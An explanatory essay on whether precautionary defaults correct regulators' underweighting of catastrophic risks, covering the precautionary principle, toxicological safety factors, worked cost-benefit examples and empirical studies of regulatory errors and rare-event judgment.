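# Precautionary defaults and regulators' underweighting of catastrophic technological risks

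## What a precautionary default is

A precautionary default is a standing rule that restricts an activity, or treats it as dangerous, until specified evidence shows otherwise. The alternative is case-by-case judgment, in which the regulator weighs the evidence on each activity with no presumption either way. Governments use precautionary defaults for food additives, pesticides and medicines, and some scholars want more of them for technologies that could cause a catastrophe. Supporters suspect that regulators underweight catastrophe, meaning that they give it less influence on a decision than its probability and size warrant, and so want lawmakers to tell regulators in advance to lean towards caution. Critics reply that regulators also overreact, and that caution can itself do harm.

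Regulators often have to decide before good evidence exists. Asbestos is the standard example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* opens with it. For years officials disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly.

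### Errors, probabilities and costs

A regulator can make a false positive error by restricting something safe, such as a harmless sweetener, or a false negative error by allowing something dangerous, such as a sweetener that causes cancer.

How well a regulator can avoid either error depends on what it knows. Under risk, in the technical sense, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a casino does with a roulette wheel. Under uncertainty, which economists also call Knightian or deep uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but cannot assign them meaningful probabilities, as with the first release of a new kind of organism. Philosophers add a third condition, ignorance, in which even the list is incomplete. For example, the chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants had not considered that they might damage the ozone layer.

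The distinction matters for cost-benefit analysis, which weights a decision's possible gains and losses by their probability and compares them in money. Suppose a flood wall costs £2 million and removes a one-in-ten chance of £50 million in damage. The expected saving is £5 million, so the wall is worth building. Without the one-in-ten figure, an analyst cannot calculate the expected saving. The analyst can guess a probability, try several, or leave the harm out of the total and mention it in the text, where readers may give it little weight.

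### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The precautionary principle is the best-known response to this gap. It is a family of principles that share the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious harm. A forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, appeared in West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Two later texts show how widely versions of the principle range.

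The weaker version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It provides that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. States are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities". A government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the threat is not serious, but not merely because the science is uncertain.

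The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the stronger text, a statement that 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators agreed at a three-day meeting that January at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They agreed that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. They also agreed that the activity's proponent, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". Whoever bears the burden must supply the evidence, and loses if it is missing. The participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave the victims to prove what injured them.

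Under Rio, uncertainty does not excuse inaction, while Wingspread requires action and puts the burden of showing safety on the proponent. Wingspread also has no threshold for how serious the harm must be and no mention of cost. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak versions as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before spending anything. He considers reversing the burden of proof a bigger step, and how big depends on what the proponent has to show.

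The Wingspread text does not address that point. In the organisers' summary, proponents vouch for an activity's "harmlessness", a standard few activities could meet if taken literally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this reading as a common misconception. The usual proposal is that proponents must prove safety up to some threshold, whereas previously opponents had to prove harm up to some threshold. The European Commission was more guarded still when it adopted the principle in 2000. Sunstein reports that it wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures, and based on an examination of costs and benefits, including the costs of doing nothing.

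### Choosing an action, weighing evidence, setting a procedure

Versions of the principle differ in function as well as in strength. Some are rules for choosing an action, and the most discussed of these is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, so it can be used under uncertainty. But other rules also work without probabilities, and they can lead to the opposite choice, as an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows.

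Hansson considers a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. The authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. One group of scientists thinks the iron will save the lake, a second thinks the lake will recover either way, and a third thinks it will die either way. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm that iron would do to animals drinking the water at −5.

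| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares the result one gets with the best result one could have had in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest gap between the two is smallest. Here that option is adding the iron. Each rule has defenders who regard it as the truly precautionary one. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would keep maximin but confine it to cases that meet four conditions: probabilities are unavailable or very shaky, people care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the dangers are realistic.

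Other versions set how strong the evidence of harm must be before anyone relies on it, and leave the choice of action open. In ordinary science, researchers guard mainly against false positives, since a false finding, once accepted, distorts later work. A regulator who waits for the same standard may fail to restrict a poison, so several philosophers want regulators to accept more false positives in order to have fewer false negatives. One worry is that anyone who discounts evidence on one side for long enough will end up with a distorted picture. Defenders answer that the lower standard belongs only in decisions about regulation, and that scientists should keep their usual one.

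The remaining kind sets a procedure that specifies who has to prove what, who takes part, and which arguments count. On one common reading, Rio is of this kind because it rules out an argument without prescribing a measure. Wingspread is a mixture because it calls for action, shifts the burden of proof, and requires an open and democratic process that examines the alternatives, including not going ahead.

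### The toxicologist's factor of 100

A precautionary default lets officials apply precaution in their routine work. *Precautionary defaults* (Sandin, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2004) defines the term for chemicals as "a cautious or pessimistic assumption" that regulators use when they lack adequate information and should replace when they get it. Until then, officials have to act on the assumption even if they do not believe it.

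Toxicologists have worked this way since the 1950s. They usually know what dose of a chemical laboratory animals can take without harm, and seldom know the same for people. So they divide:

acceptable human dose = highest harmless animal dose ÷ (10 × 10)

One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other allows for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable human dose is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

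*Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) reports that two toxicologists, Lehman and Fitzhugh, introduced the factor of 100, that a joint committee of the United Nations' food and health agencies adopted it in 1958, and that its division into two factors of ten was a later interpretation. The guidance, which the European Food Safety Authority published in October 2026, keeps the factor but recommends that an international expert group re-examine its basis. Regulators worldwide use the factor, so Europe could hardly change it alone.

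The same guidance explains how better data can replace the default one part at a time. The first ten is the product of 4.0, for differences in how animals and people absorb and clear a chemical, and 2.5, for differences in how their tissues respond to it. If measurements show that rats and people absorb and clear a particular chemical alike, the 4.0 becomes 1, the overall factor falls from 100 to 25, and the acceptable dose in the example rises from 0.5 to 2 milligrams. Other data could lower the acceptable dose.

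A precautionary default need not be a worst-case assumption. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* recounts that Andrew Renwick, the toxicologist who subdivided the two factors of ten, considered them adequate rather than extreme. Some defaults are not precautionary. For example, European assessors who lack data on body weight assume an adult weighs 70 kilograms because that is close to the average.

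A regulator with no official presumption may still, in practice, have a default that favours permission. Hansson and Rudén (2008), in *A risk‐neutral default for chemical risk management*, point out that in many decisions about industrial chemicals, a lack of toxicity data has the same consequences as a lack of toxicity. In May 2025, Donald Trump made a default against precaution explicit. Under his executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, American agencies should rely on "overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where the assumptions are "otherwise pertinent". The last exception is broad, so the order's effect depends heavily on how agencies interpret it.

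### The four parts of a default

Every precautionary default has a trigger, a burden and standard of proof, a restriction, and an exit rule. The US rule on food additives, *Safety factors to be considered* in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains all four in one sentence. An additive may not exceed one hundredth of the highest dose shown to be harmless to animals, unless someone submits evidence justifying a different safety factor.

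The trigger is what makes the default apply. For food additives, a proposal to use one is enough, even without a sign of danger. Other defaults apply only when there is such a sign. In the general form given by the economist Alan Randall, regulators should respond with a remedy more potent than R when a threat is more serious than T and the evidence for it is stronger than E. The lower lawmakers set E and T, the more activities the default covers. Randall's formula does not specify who must produce evidence once the default applies, or when the remedy should end.

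The burden and standard of proof fill the first of those gaps. Under the additive rule, a company that brings no evidence must accept the factor of 100, so missing data counts against it. The burden of proof also affects how much data is produced. A firm has a reason to run tests if it must show that its product is safe, but may prefer not to find out if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. In some industries the evidence takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The party that runs the system makes this argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this sense of the term through safety engineering.

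The restriction can be milder than a ban. The lawyer Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein adopts, distinguishes four strengths of precaution. The weakest only allows regulators to act despite uncertainty. The second keeps an activity some margin below the level at which harm has appeared, as the factor of 100 does. The third requires the best available technology and the fourth prohibits the activity, in both cases unless its proponents can show that there is no appreciable risk. Sunstein adds that precaution could also take the form of a duty to disclose the danger or a financial incentive to reduce it.

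The exit rule is the stated evidence, date or procedure by which the default relaxes or ends, and it can matter more than the restriction. American pesticide law, for example, has a default that is strict on paper. Since 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency has had to apply an extra tenfold margin for infants and children when it sets limits on residues in food, on top of the usual hundredfold margin. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* allows the agency to use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that it will be safe for infants and children.

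In practice the agency has often used the exception to this default. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, reviewed the agency's assessments of 59 pesticides. For pesticides other than organophosphates, a group of insecticides that attack the nervous system, the agency had added a children's factor in 4 of 31 assessments of short-term exposure through food and in 5 of 41 assessments of long-term exposure. Some of those factors were threefold rather than tenfold. For the organophosphates, the agency proposed the full tenfold factor in 2015, then reversed itself on one of them, chlorpyrifos, in 2017.

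Naidenko, who works for an environmental advocacy group, regards this as a missed opportunity to protect children. The counts can also be read more favorably, since the agency mostly kept the extra factor where it saw gaps in the data, which is roughly what the statute intends. They don't show whether the data were good enough in the other cases, which has to be judged pesticide by pesticide. Under the statute, the agency itself decides whether it has "reliable data", so applying the default still involves a good deal of case-by-case judgment.

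## The argument for a rule, and the reply that bias cuts both ways

Officials still have to judge evidence under a default, as they do with American pesticides, so lawmakers need a reason to bind them at all. The main reason is that a rule can give better results over many cases than the judgment of the people who would otherwise decide, even if it errs in some. For catastrophic risks, this argument has four premises.

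1. Regulators underweight catastrophic harms that they cannot quantify.
2. The bias is systematic, so their errors do not cancel out over many decisions.
3. A precautionary default corrects the bias at an acceptable cost.
4. No better correction is available.

If all four premises are true, lawmakers should adopt the default. Different scholars have defended different premises. Sunstein has provided some of the best support for the argument and also the best-known objection to it.

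### Why regulators might underweight catastrophe

Catastrophes are hard to quantify because they are rare. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, explains the problem through the tails of probability distributions, where the extreme outcomes lie. Under a bell curve, an event more than six standard deviations above the average is over a million times rarer than an event more than three standard deviations above it. Many complex systems follow something closer to a power law, in which an event's probability is proportional to its size raised to a fixed negative exponent. If the exponent is −2, an event twice as large is still a quarter as likely. Past records seldom include tail events, so analysts often cannot tell which curve applies. Those who assume a bell curve give extreme outcomes very little weight.

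Some agencies leave such harms out altogether. Farber's example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements on nuclear facilities because it could not quantify the risk. The Commission in effect treated an unknown probability as zero in those documents, which is underweighting. However, an agency can omit a harm from one document and still guard against it by other means.

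In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that precautions against the worst case make sense when a catastrophe is possible, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. For example, a yearly one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people has the same expected toll as ten certain deaths a year, but people can easily treat it as zero. He adds that politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay for a precaution now and its benefits are far in the future.

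Sunstein calls the psychological failure only "occasional", though, and occasional failures could be random. The bias is systematic only if something keeps pushing decisions the same way. Political delay might do that, and the philosopher Daniel Steel has a broader account of it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, delay is more likely than precaution when an influential party stands to gain in the short term and the harm is uncertain or distant. A company knows what a restriction would cost it and can lobby against it, while many future victims do not know they will be harmed. Steel's account gives no reason to expect underweighting where the likely victims are well organised or nobody powerful stands to gain, so it supports a default for some technologies better than for others.

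The philosopher Stephen John has argued that past failures to act on early warnings are inductive evidence that governments should change how they regulate. But the record of regulators' errors is probably lopsided. When a regulator permits something dangerous, people fall ill and eventually someone investigates, whereas usually nobody finds out when it blocks something safe. A list of past failures therefore shows that regulators sometimes miss real dangers, but establishing which way they lean would require counting both kinds of error.

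John's *In Defence of Bad Science and Irrational Policies* (2010) offers a justification that does not depend on bias. He sees precautionary thinking as reflecting a wish to distinguish the environmental harms we do from those we merely allow. In his view, no simple version of that distinction is tenable, but an account of equity between people can capture its appeal and justify precautionary policies. If he is right, regulators could have reason to be cautious even if their past errors were balanced. But his account gives less support to a standing rule, because he wants agencies to act equitably and accepts that they might do so without appealing to the precautionary principle.

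In a 2003 article that Farber discusses, the law professor David Dana used the psychology to argue for a rule. Critics had traced the precautionary principle to defects in human reasoning, and Dana replied that the principle may help correct those defects. He also expected it to generate more information about risks and to give advocates of regulation an argument for demanding better analysis. If he is right about the information, a default could make regulators more cautious and also better at telling dangerous technologies from safe ones.

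### Risks on every side

Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle because precautions create risks too. If a government bans a pesticide that might cause cancer, farmers may switch to a worse one or grow less food. A principle that forbids every step that might do harm therefore forbids both banning the pesticide and leaving it on sale. Sunstein concludes that the principle, taken seriously, "leads in no direction at all".

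Many people nevertheless feel that the precautionary principle gives clear guidance. Sunstein attributes this to habits of mind that lead them to see only some of the risks. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain (loss aversion), so they notice what a new product might take from them and overlook what they would lose by going without it. Many also believe that nature is benign, so they see human intervention as the main source of danger. People judge a hazard by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), which is why air travel worries the public more than heat waves do. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is (probability neglect). Sunstein adds that people often fail to follow a regulation's effects through the whole system, and that some invoke precaution out of self-interest, as European farmers do against American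 competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

Most of these habits push towards too much caution, so they seem to contradict the claim that people underweight catastrophe. But availability can push either way. Sunstein (2005), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, argues that it makes some risks stand out from the rest. A hazard that has just caused a disaster will stand out, but people may neglect a catastrophe that has never happened because they have no memories of it. The case for a default is therefore stronger for unprecedented catastrophes than for new technologies in general.

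The psychology of the public is only indirect evidence about officials, who have training and data but also answer to the public. The economists Viscusi and Gayer argue that behavioural and political biases affect government policies too. *Behavioral Economics and Biased Regulators*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, lists biases that pull in opposite directions. Availability and hindsight make past disasters look more probable than they were, while optimism leads people to underestimate their own chance of a bad outcome, and short-sightedness may lead regulators to neglect long-run costs. A list like this cannot show which biases have the larger effect.

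Randall points out that the paralysis objection assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. But most versions require a serious threat, and often one side's risks are much larger. Steel would also require any version to be consistent, so that it never forbids the precaution it recommends. These replies show that a precautionary default can be coherent, but not that it does more good than harm. That depends on how many dangerous and useful technologies it stops, and how much harm or good each would have done.

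### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 new technologies, 95 are benign and each benefits society by 10 units. The other five each bring the same benefit but also carry an expected loss of 300 units, for example from a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys 30,000. Allowing one of these five therefore produces an expected net loss of 290.

Regulators who judge case by case block 20% of the dangerous technologies and 2% of the benign ones. Under a precautionary default, they block 90% of the dangerous and 30% of the benign. These percentages are averages, so the number of technologies blocked need not be a whole number.

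| | Dangerous ones allowed | Benign ones allowed | Result from dangerous ones | Result from benign ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case judgment | 4 | 93.1 | −1,160 | +931 | −229 |
| Precautionary default | 0.5 | 66.5 | −145 | +665 | +520 |

The default scores 749 higher than case-by-case judgment, even though it blocks nearly 27 more benign technologies and only 3.5 more dangerous ones. The numbers favour caution so strongly that a ban on all 100 technologies, which would score zero, would also beat case-by-case judgment.

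The default is better when the expected loss from a dangerous technology is above 86. It blocks additional benign technologies that would have been worth 266, but it also blocks 3.5 more dangerous ones, and blocking each of those saves the expected loss minus 10. The two sides are equal when the expected loss is 86. Regulators who cannot estimate the loss exactly can still ask whether it is plausibly above 86, which economists call break-even analysis.

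The example so far assumes that the benign technologies bring only modest benefits. Sunstein objects that some of them would prevent disasters. If five of the 95, perhaps vaccines or flood defences, would each avert an expected loss of 300, the default forgoes a further 420 in expected benefits by blocking an additional 28% of them. Its advantage over case-by-case judgment falls from 749 to 329, and the expected loss from a dangerous technology at which it breaks even rises from 86 to 206. With nine disaster-preventing technologies, the default would do worse than case-by-case judgment even if a dangerous technology's expected loss were 300.

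In general, the default does better when

p × D × (L − v) > (1 − p) × B × w

Here p is the share of technologies that are dangerous, L is the expected loss from each dangerous technology, and v is the benefit it would bring. The average value of a benign technology, including any harm it would avert, is w. The default blocks an additional share D of dangerous technologies and an additional share B of benign ones. In the original example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.70 × 290, or 10.15 per technology considered, and the right side is 0.95 × 0.28 × 10, or 2.66.

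The result depends heavily on how regulators behave without the default, even when the technologies are the same. Suppose regulators are already strict and block 90% of the dangerous technologies and 30% of the benign ones. A default that raises those shares to 97% and 60% lowers the total from 520 to 336.5, because it blocks only 0.35 additional dangerous technologies but 28.5 additional benign ones. It would raise the total only if the expected loss from each dangerous technology were above about 824. So a supporter of the default has to know how lax regulators already are, as well as how dangerous the technologies might be.

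### Precaution as a matter of misclassification costs

Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, reach a similar inequality from statistics. Scientists conventionally call a result significant if a result at least as strong would turn up less than 5% of the time by chance. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended 5% in the 1920s as a convenient limit, and it became entrenched partly because printed tables gave only a few thresholds. The 5% threshold stays the same whatever the consequences of an error, but Kaivanto and Kwon argue that in policy the threshold should depend on those consequences.

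They use signal-detection theory, a method for sorting cases into two groups on imperfect evidence. Applied to the example, it has the regulator look at the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the technology is dangerous than if it is benign. The regulator should restrict the technology when that ratio exceeds

(benign share ÷ dangerous share) × (cost of blocking a benign one ÷ cost of allowing a dangerous one)

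With the numbers above, the threshold is (95 ÷ 5) × (10 ÷ 290), or about 0.66. Because this is below 1, the regulator should sometimes restrict a technology even when the evidence points slightly towards safety. The default as a whole also meets the threshold, because it blocks an additional 70% of dangerous technologies and 28% of benign ones, a ratio of 2.5.

The theory also shows that the example assumes the default improves the evidence, as Dana expected. Suppose regulators give each technology a danger score, and the scores of the benign and dangerous ones form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If the case-by-case regulators only lowered their cut-off until they blocked 30% of the benign technologies, they would block about 75% of the dangerous ones, whereas the default in the example blocks 90%. Without better evidence, the total would be about 309 instead of 520, and the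 break-even loss about 106 instead of 86. Caution alone accounts for most of the gain here, but a default that produces no new evidence is worth noticeably less.

When the evidence barely separates the two groups, the best policy moves to an extreme. Kaivanto and Kwon describe conditions in which regulators should restrict the whole class, and they argue that the weak (Rio) version of the precautionary principle leads to the same decisions. If the scores follow bell curves, though, the best policy is to restrict nearly all of the class, since a very low score is still good evidence of safety.

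Regulators without useful evidence should block all 100 technologies in the example, because allowing them all would give a total of −500. If only one in 100 were dangerous, the same regulators should allow them all, because the total would be +700. Poor evidence does not favour caution by itself. It makes the decision depend more on the starting odds and the size of the gains and losses, which regulators often do not know.

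Kaivanto and Kwon's defence does not cover the strongest versions of the principle, which they find cannot be justified by costs and probabilities alone. They use psychology to explain why people hold those versions. One factor is omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm through inaction to the same harm through action. Someone who sees launching a product as an action, and going without it as an inaction, will be more troubled by the harm the product does than by the harm it would have prevented.

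Sunstein criticises people for taking precautions against an industry's product but not against the side effects of banning it. Omission bias helps to explain this inconsistency, but does not excuse it unless people have a moral reason to treat the two harms differently. Kaivanto and Kwon allow that they might, since part of omission bias may reflect a duty to do no harm. The bias can also work against caution, because an official who thinks of the restriction as the action may be too reluctant to impose it.

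### Whether something better than a default is available

If regulators knew the costs and the odds, they could set the best threshold for each technology and would not need a default. Kaivanto and Kwon doubt that public debate can sustain such a technical method. They call the precautionary principle a "patch", in the software sense, because it approximates the right threshold in a form that people can understand. This is a reason to have some simple rule, but it does not settle how strict the rule should be, and a badly chosen rule could be further from the best threshold than the judgment it replaces.

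Steel's historical argument leaves a similar gap. Even if a systematic pattern of serious errors calls for a corrective, as he assumes, a default is only one option. Governments could instead correct the estimates that go into cost-benefit analysis. In 2003, Sunstein advised taking a wider view of the risks on all sides, and he did not try to develop a replacement for the precautionary principle. His advice may be sound, but it depends on the same officials whose judgment is in question. If they neglect unquantified catastrophes out of habit or under political pressure, urging them to look more widely may change little.

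Delay is another alternative when the harm would be irreversible. Sunstein's companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), recommends that regulators who know too little about such a harm buy an "option" to prevent it later, as an investor pays to keep a choice open. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 800. Launching it now has an expected value of 90 − 80, or 10, so a simple calculation favours going ahead. But suppose regulators could learn which outcome to expect by waiting a year, and the wait would reduce the benefit by only 5. They could then allow the launch only if the technology was safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × 95, or 85.5.

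Waiting is worth so much here because the regulator learns something. A year's delay without any tests would only cost money. Inaction can also be irreversible. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke give the example of greenhouse gases, which build up in the atmosphere while governments wait. The option argument therefore supports a temporary restriction with a plan for getting evidence, but gives little support to an indefinite one.

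### Who writes the rule and who applies it

Legislators have biases too, and the officials who decide whether a technology triggers the rule may be the same ones the rule is meant to correct. If they underweight catastrophic risks, they may not recognize that the default applies.

Defenders can answer that legislators decide under different conditions. When they write a general rule, they do not yet know which future products it will stop, and no company comes to them with an investment at stake. That should weaken the pressure Steel describes. The answer is less convincing for an established industry, whose members know they will bear the costs. Legislators who act just after a disaster may also overreact, for the reasons Sunstein gives.

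The problem with the trigger is easier to measure. In the original example, the default saves 1,015 by blocking more dangerous technologies and gives up 266 by blocking more benign ones. If officials decide which technologies the default covers, and the rest get ordinary case-by-case judgment, the default still does some good as long as officials apply it to dangerous technologies at least 26% as often as to benign ones. Even fairly poor judges of danger could manage that. But if an industry had enough influence to get the most dangerous products exempted, the default could do more harm than good, because it would apply mainly to harmless ones.

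Lawmakers can avoid the problem with a trigger that needs little judgment, such as the American rule that covers every proposed food additive. A broad trigger, however, covers more benign products. A narrower one, such as a requirement for credible evidence of a serious threat, exempts many of them but restores the officials' discretion.

### Benefits that nobody has quantified

Analysts leave some benefits of new technologies out of their totals, as well as catastrophic harms, because the benefits can be just as hard to estimate, particularly if people have not yet found a technology's best uses. A rule that gives extra weight to unquantified harms and none to unquantified benefits replaces the existing bias with one against new technology.

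One reply is that benefits have better advocates, because a company has every reason to advertise what its product can do. This is true of benefits that buyers pay for, but less so of averting a disaster, since the people who would have suffered do not know who protected them. The law can reinforce the imbalance. As Kaivanto and Kwon note, a manufacturer in a common-law country is liable for harm that its products cause, but not for harm that it could have prevented by making a vaccine.

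Farber's solution is to count the best case as well as the worst. Under his "α-precautionary principle", officials identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then choose the option with the highest value of

α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how pessimistic the decision-maker is. At 1, the method becomes maximin. Suppose α is 0.6, and two technologies could each cause a loss of 1,000. If the first could bring a gain of at most 100, its score is −600 + 40, or −560, so blocking it, which scores zero, is better. If the second could bring a gain of 2,000, its score is −600 + 800, or +200, so allowing it is better. Farber reports that his method supports a highly precautionary approach to climate change and a less precautionary one to nanotechnology.

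The method does not specify α, and a sufficiently pessimistic official would block both technologies. It also uses only the two extremes, so enthusiasts and alarmists can influence the result by stretching what counts as plausible. Its advantage is that these choices are visible. Politicians can argue about how pessimistic to be without mastering a technical model, and both sides have to state what they hope for or fear.

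### A bias that changes direction

The availability heuristic may make regulators too lax after a long quiet period and too strict just after an accident. A default with a fixed degree of caution cannot correct both errors, because it helps in the quiet years but adds to the overreaction after an accident.

A fixed default may still be better than none when the bias changes direction, but only if regulators are lax often enough or the lost benefits are small enough. In the original example, the default gains 749 when regulators are lax and loses 183.5 when they are already strict. With only those two conditions, it would do more good than harm overall if regulators were lax more than about 20% of the time. If five of the benign technologies would avert disasters, the gain in lax periods falls to 329 and the loss in strict periods rises to 633.5, so regulators would have to be lax about two-thirds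 of the time.

In these calculations, the default adds caution to whatever the regulators would have done anyway. Lawmakers could instead set a minimum, such as a list of tests that every product must pass, and leave the regulators' own standards alone where they are already higher. In the original example, a minimum that blocked 90% of the dangerous technologies and 30% of the benign ones would bring the full gain of 749 when regulators were lax, and would change nothing when they already blocked those shares. A minimum would not correct regulators who are too strict. That would require an exit rule that works against the regulator's inclination, such as a date when a restriction lapses unless the agency produces new evidence for it.

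## What studies show about the direction of regulators' errors

Whether a precautionary default would help depends on how lax regulators already are. Single cases cannot settle that, because each side can cite many that support its view, so several groups of researchers have compared many hazards. They found regulators too lax in some cases and too strict in others. Most of their evidence concerns ordinary harms, such as cancer from food additives, and is only indirectly relevant to catastrophes.

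### Late lessons and false alarms

The best-known evidence that regulators do too little is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume history (2001 and 2013). The first volume has 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos and mad cow disease. According to its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared and how the authorities responded. In every case there was an early warning and no preventive action.

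The editors had picked the cases, though, so the uniform result is weak evidence of how regulators usually behave. They invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, compiling 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They checked each against the scientific literature, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist, and four of the 88 cases met that standard.

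| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only some of the risks | 7 |
| The precaution traded one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four cases were a warning label on saccharin, the US Food and Drug Administration's long reluctance to approve irradiated food, a 1976 national vaccination campaign against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a blight destroyed the harvest.

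The review is a useful check on critics of precaution, since many of their standard examples turned out to be real dangers, including acid rain, radon in houses and second-hand smoke. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries deliberately encourage claims of over-regulation. But four in 88 is the share of published complaints that passed a demanding test, not the rate at which regulators overreact, and most of the complaints came from four publications. Nobody knows how many needless restrictions drew no complaint, or how many justified ones there were to compare them with.

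The test also leaves out unsettled hazards. If all 32 proved harmless, and regulators had restricted every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. The test also excludes alarms that regulators never acted on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, so a false alarm can do harm without any regulation. If a risk is real, the test does not count the case as a false alarm, however much the regulator overspends on it.

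Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that false positives are rare compared with false negatives. That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, because neither *Late lessons* nor the critics' complaints are a representative sample of regulators' decisions.

### Errors that leave no record

The earlier example of 100 technologies shows the problem with studying only disasters. Lax regulators allowed four dangerous technologies and blocked 1.9 benign ones, while strict regulators allowed 0.5 dangerous ones and blocked 28.5 benign ones. A historian who studied only the disasters would find only failures to act in both cases, even though 98% of the strict regulators' errors were blocking benign technologies.

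Collecting complaints about over-regulation does not solve the problem, because a needless ban and a ban that saved thousands of lives leave the same record, a product that nobody used. Critics can therefore mistake a successful precaution for an overreaction. According to PreventionWeb, five stories in the second volume of *Late lessons* illustrate the benefits of responding quickly to a warning. But historians can usually document such a success only by comparing it with something else, such as a country that waited.

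Officials see the same lopsided record, which may make some of them, especially drug regulators, more afraid of approving a harmful product than of delaying a good one.

### How people treat rare events

Experiments avoid these problems because the experimenter knows the true odds. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave participants choices between simple gambles. Some read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Others learned about each gamble by drawing sample outcomes from it, as many times as they liked, before making one choice that counted.

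In one of the choices, which resembles a decision about a precaution, participants could accept a certain loss of 3 or run a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss is 3.2, so the certain loss is like an insurance premium set slightly below the expected loss it removes. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, reports that 64% of the people who had read the odds took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned the odds by sampling.

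The pattern was similar for gains. Among people who read the odds, 48% chose a 10% chance of winning 32 over a certain 3, compared with 20% of those who sampled. People who learn from experience behave as if rare events, good or bad, matter less than they should, while people who read the odds tend to behave as if they matter more than they should.

Small samples explain much of the difference, but not all of it. When one option was certain and the other risky, participants typically made 14 draws in total. If seven of those came from the risky option, someone facing a 10% chance of a loss had a 48% chance of never seeing it. In 36% of all trials where people chose when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome. But Wulff and colleagues still found a gap where the sampled frequencies closely matched the true odds.

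The same arithmetic applies to regulators. If a disaster strikes once in 1,000 years on average, there is a 95% chance that an agency's 50 years of records contain no example of it. Officials who rely on those records will tend to underweight the disaster, while officials who read a report estimating its probability may overweight it.

Later experiments support the basic finding but show that the effect depends on the options people choose between. Wulff and colleagues pooled 80 datasets, in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices from experience. On the most common measure, choices from description and from experience differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, and grew as the rare event became rarer. It almost disappeared when both options were risky.

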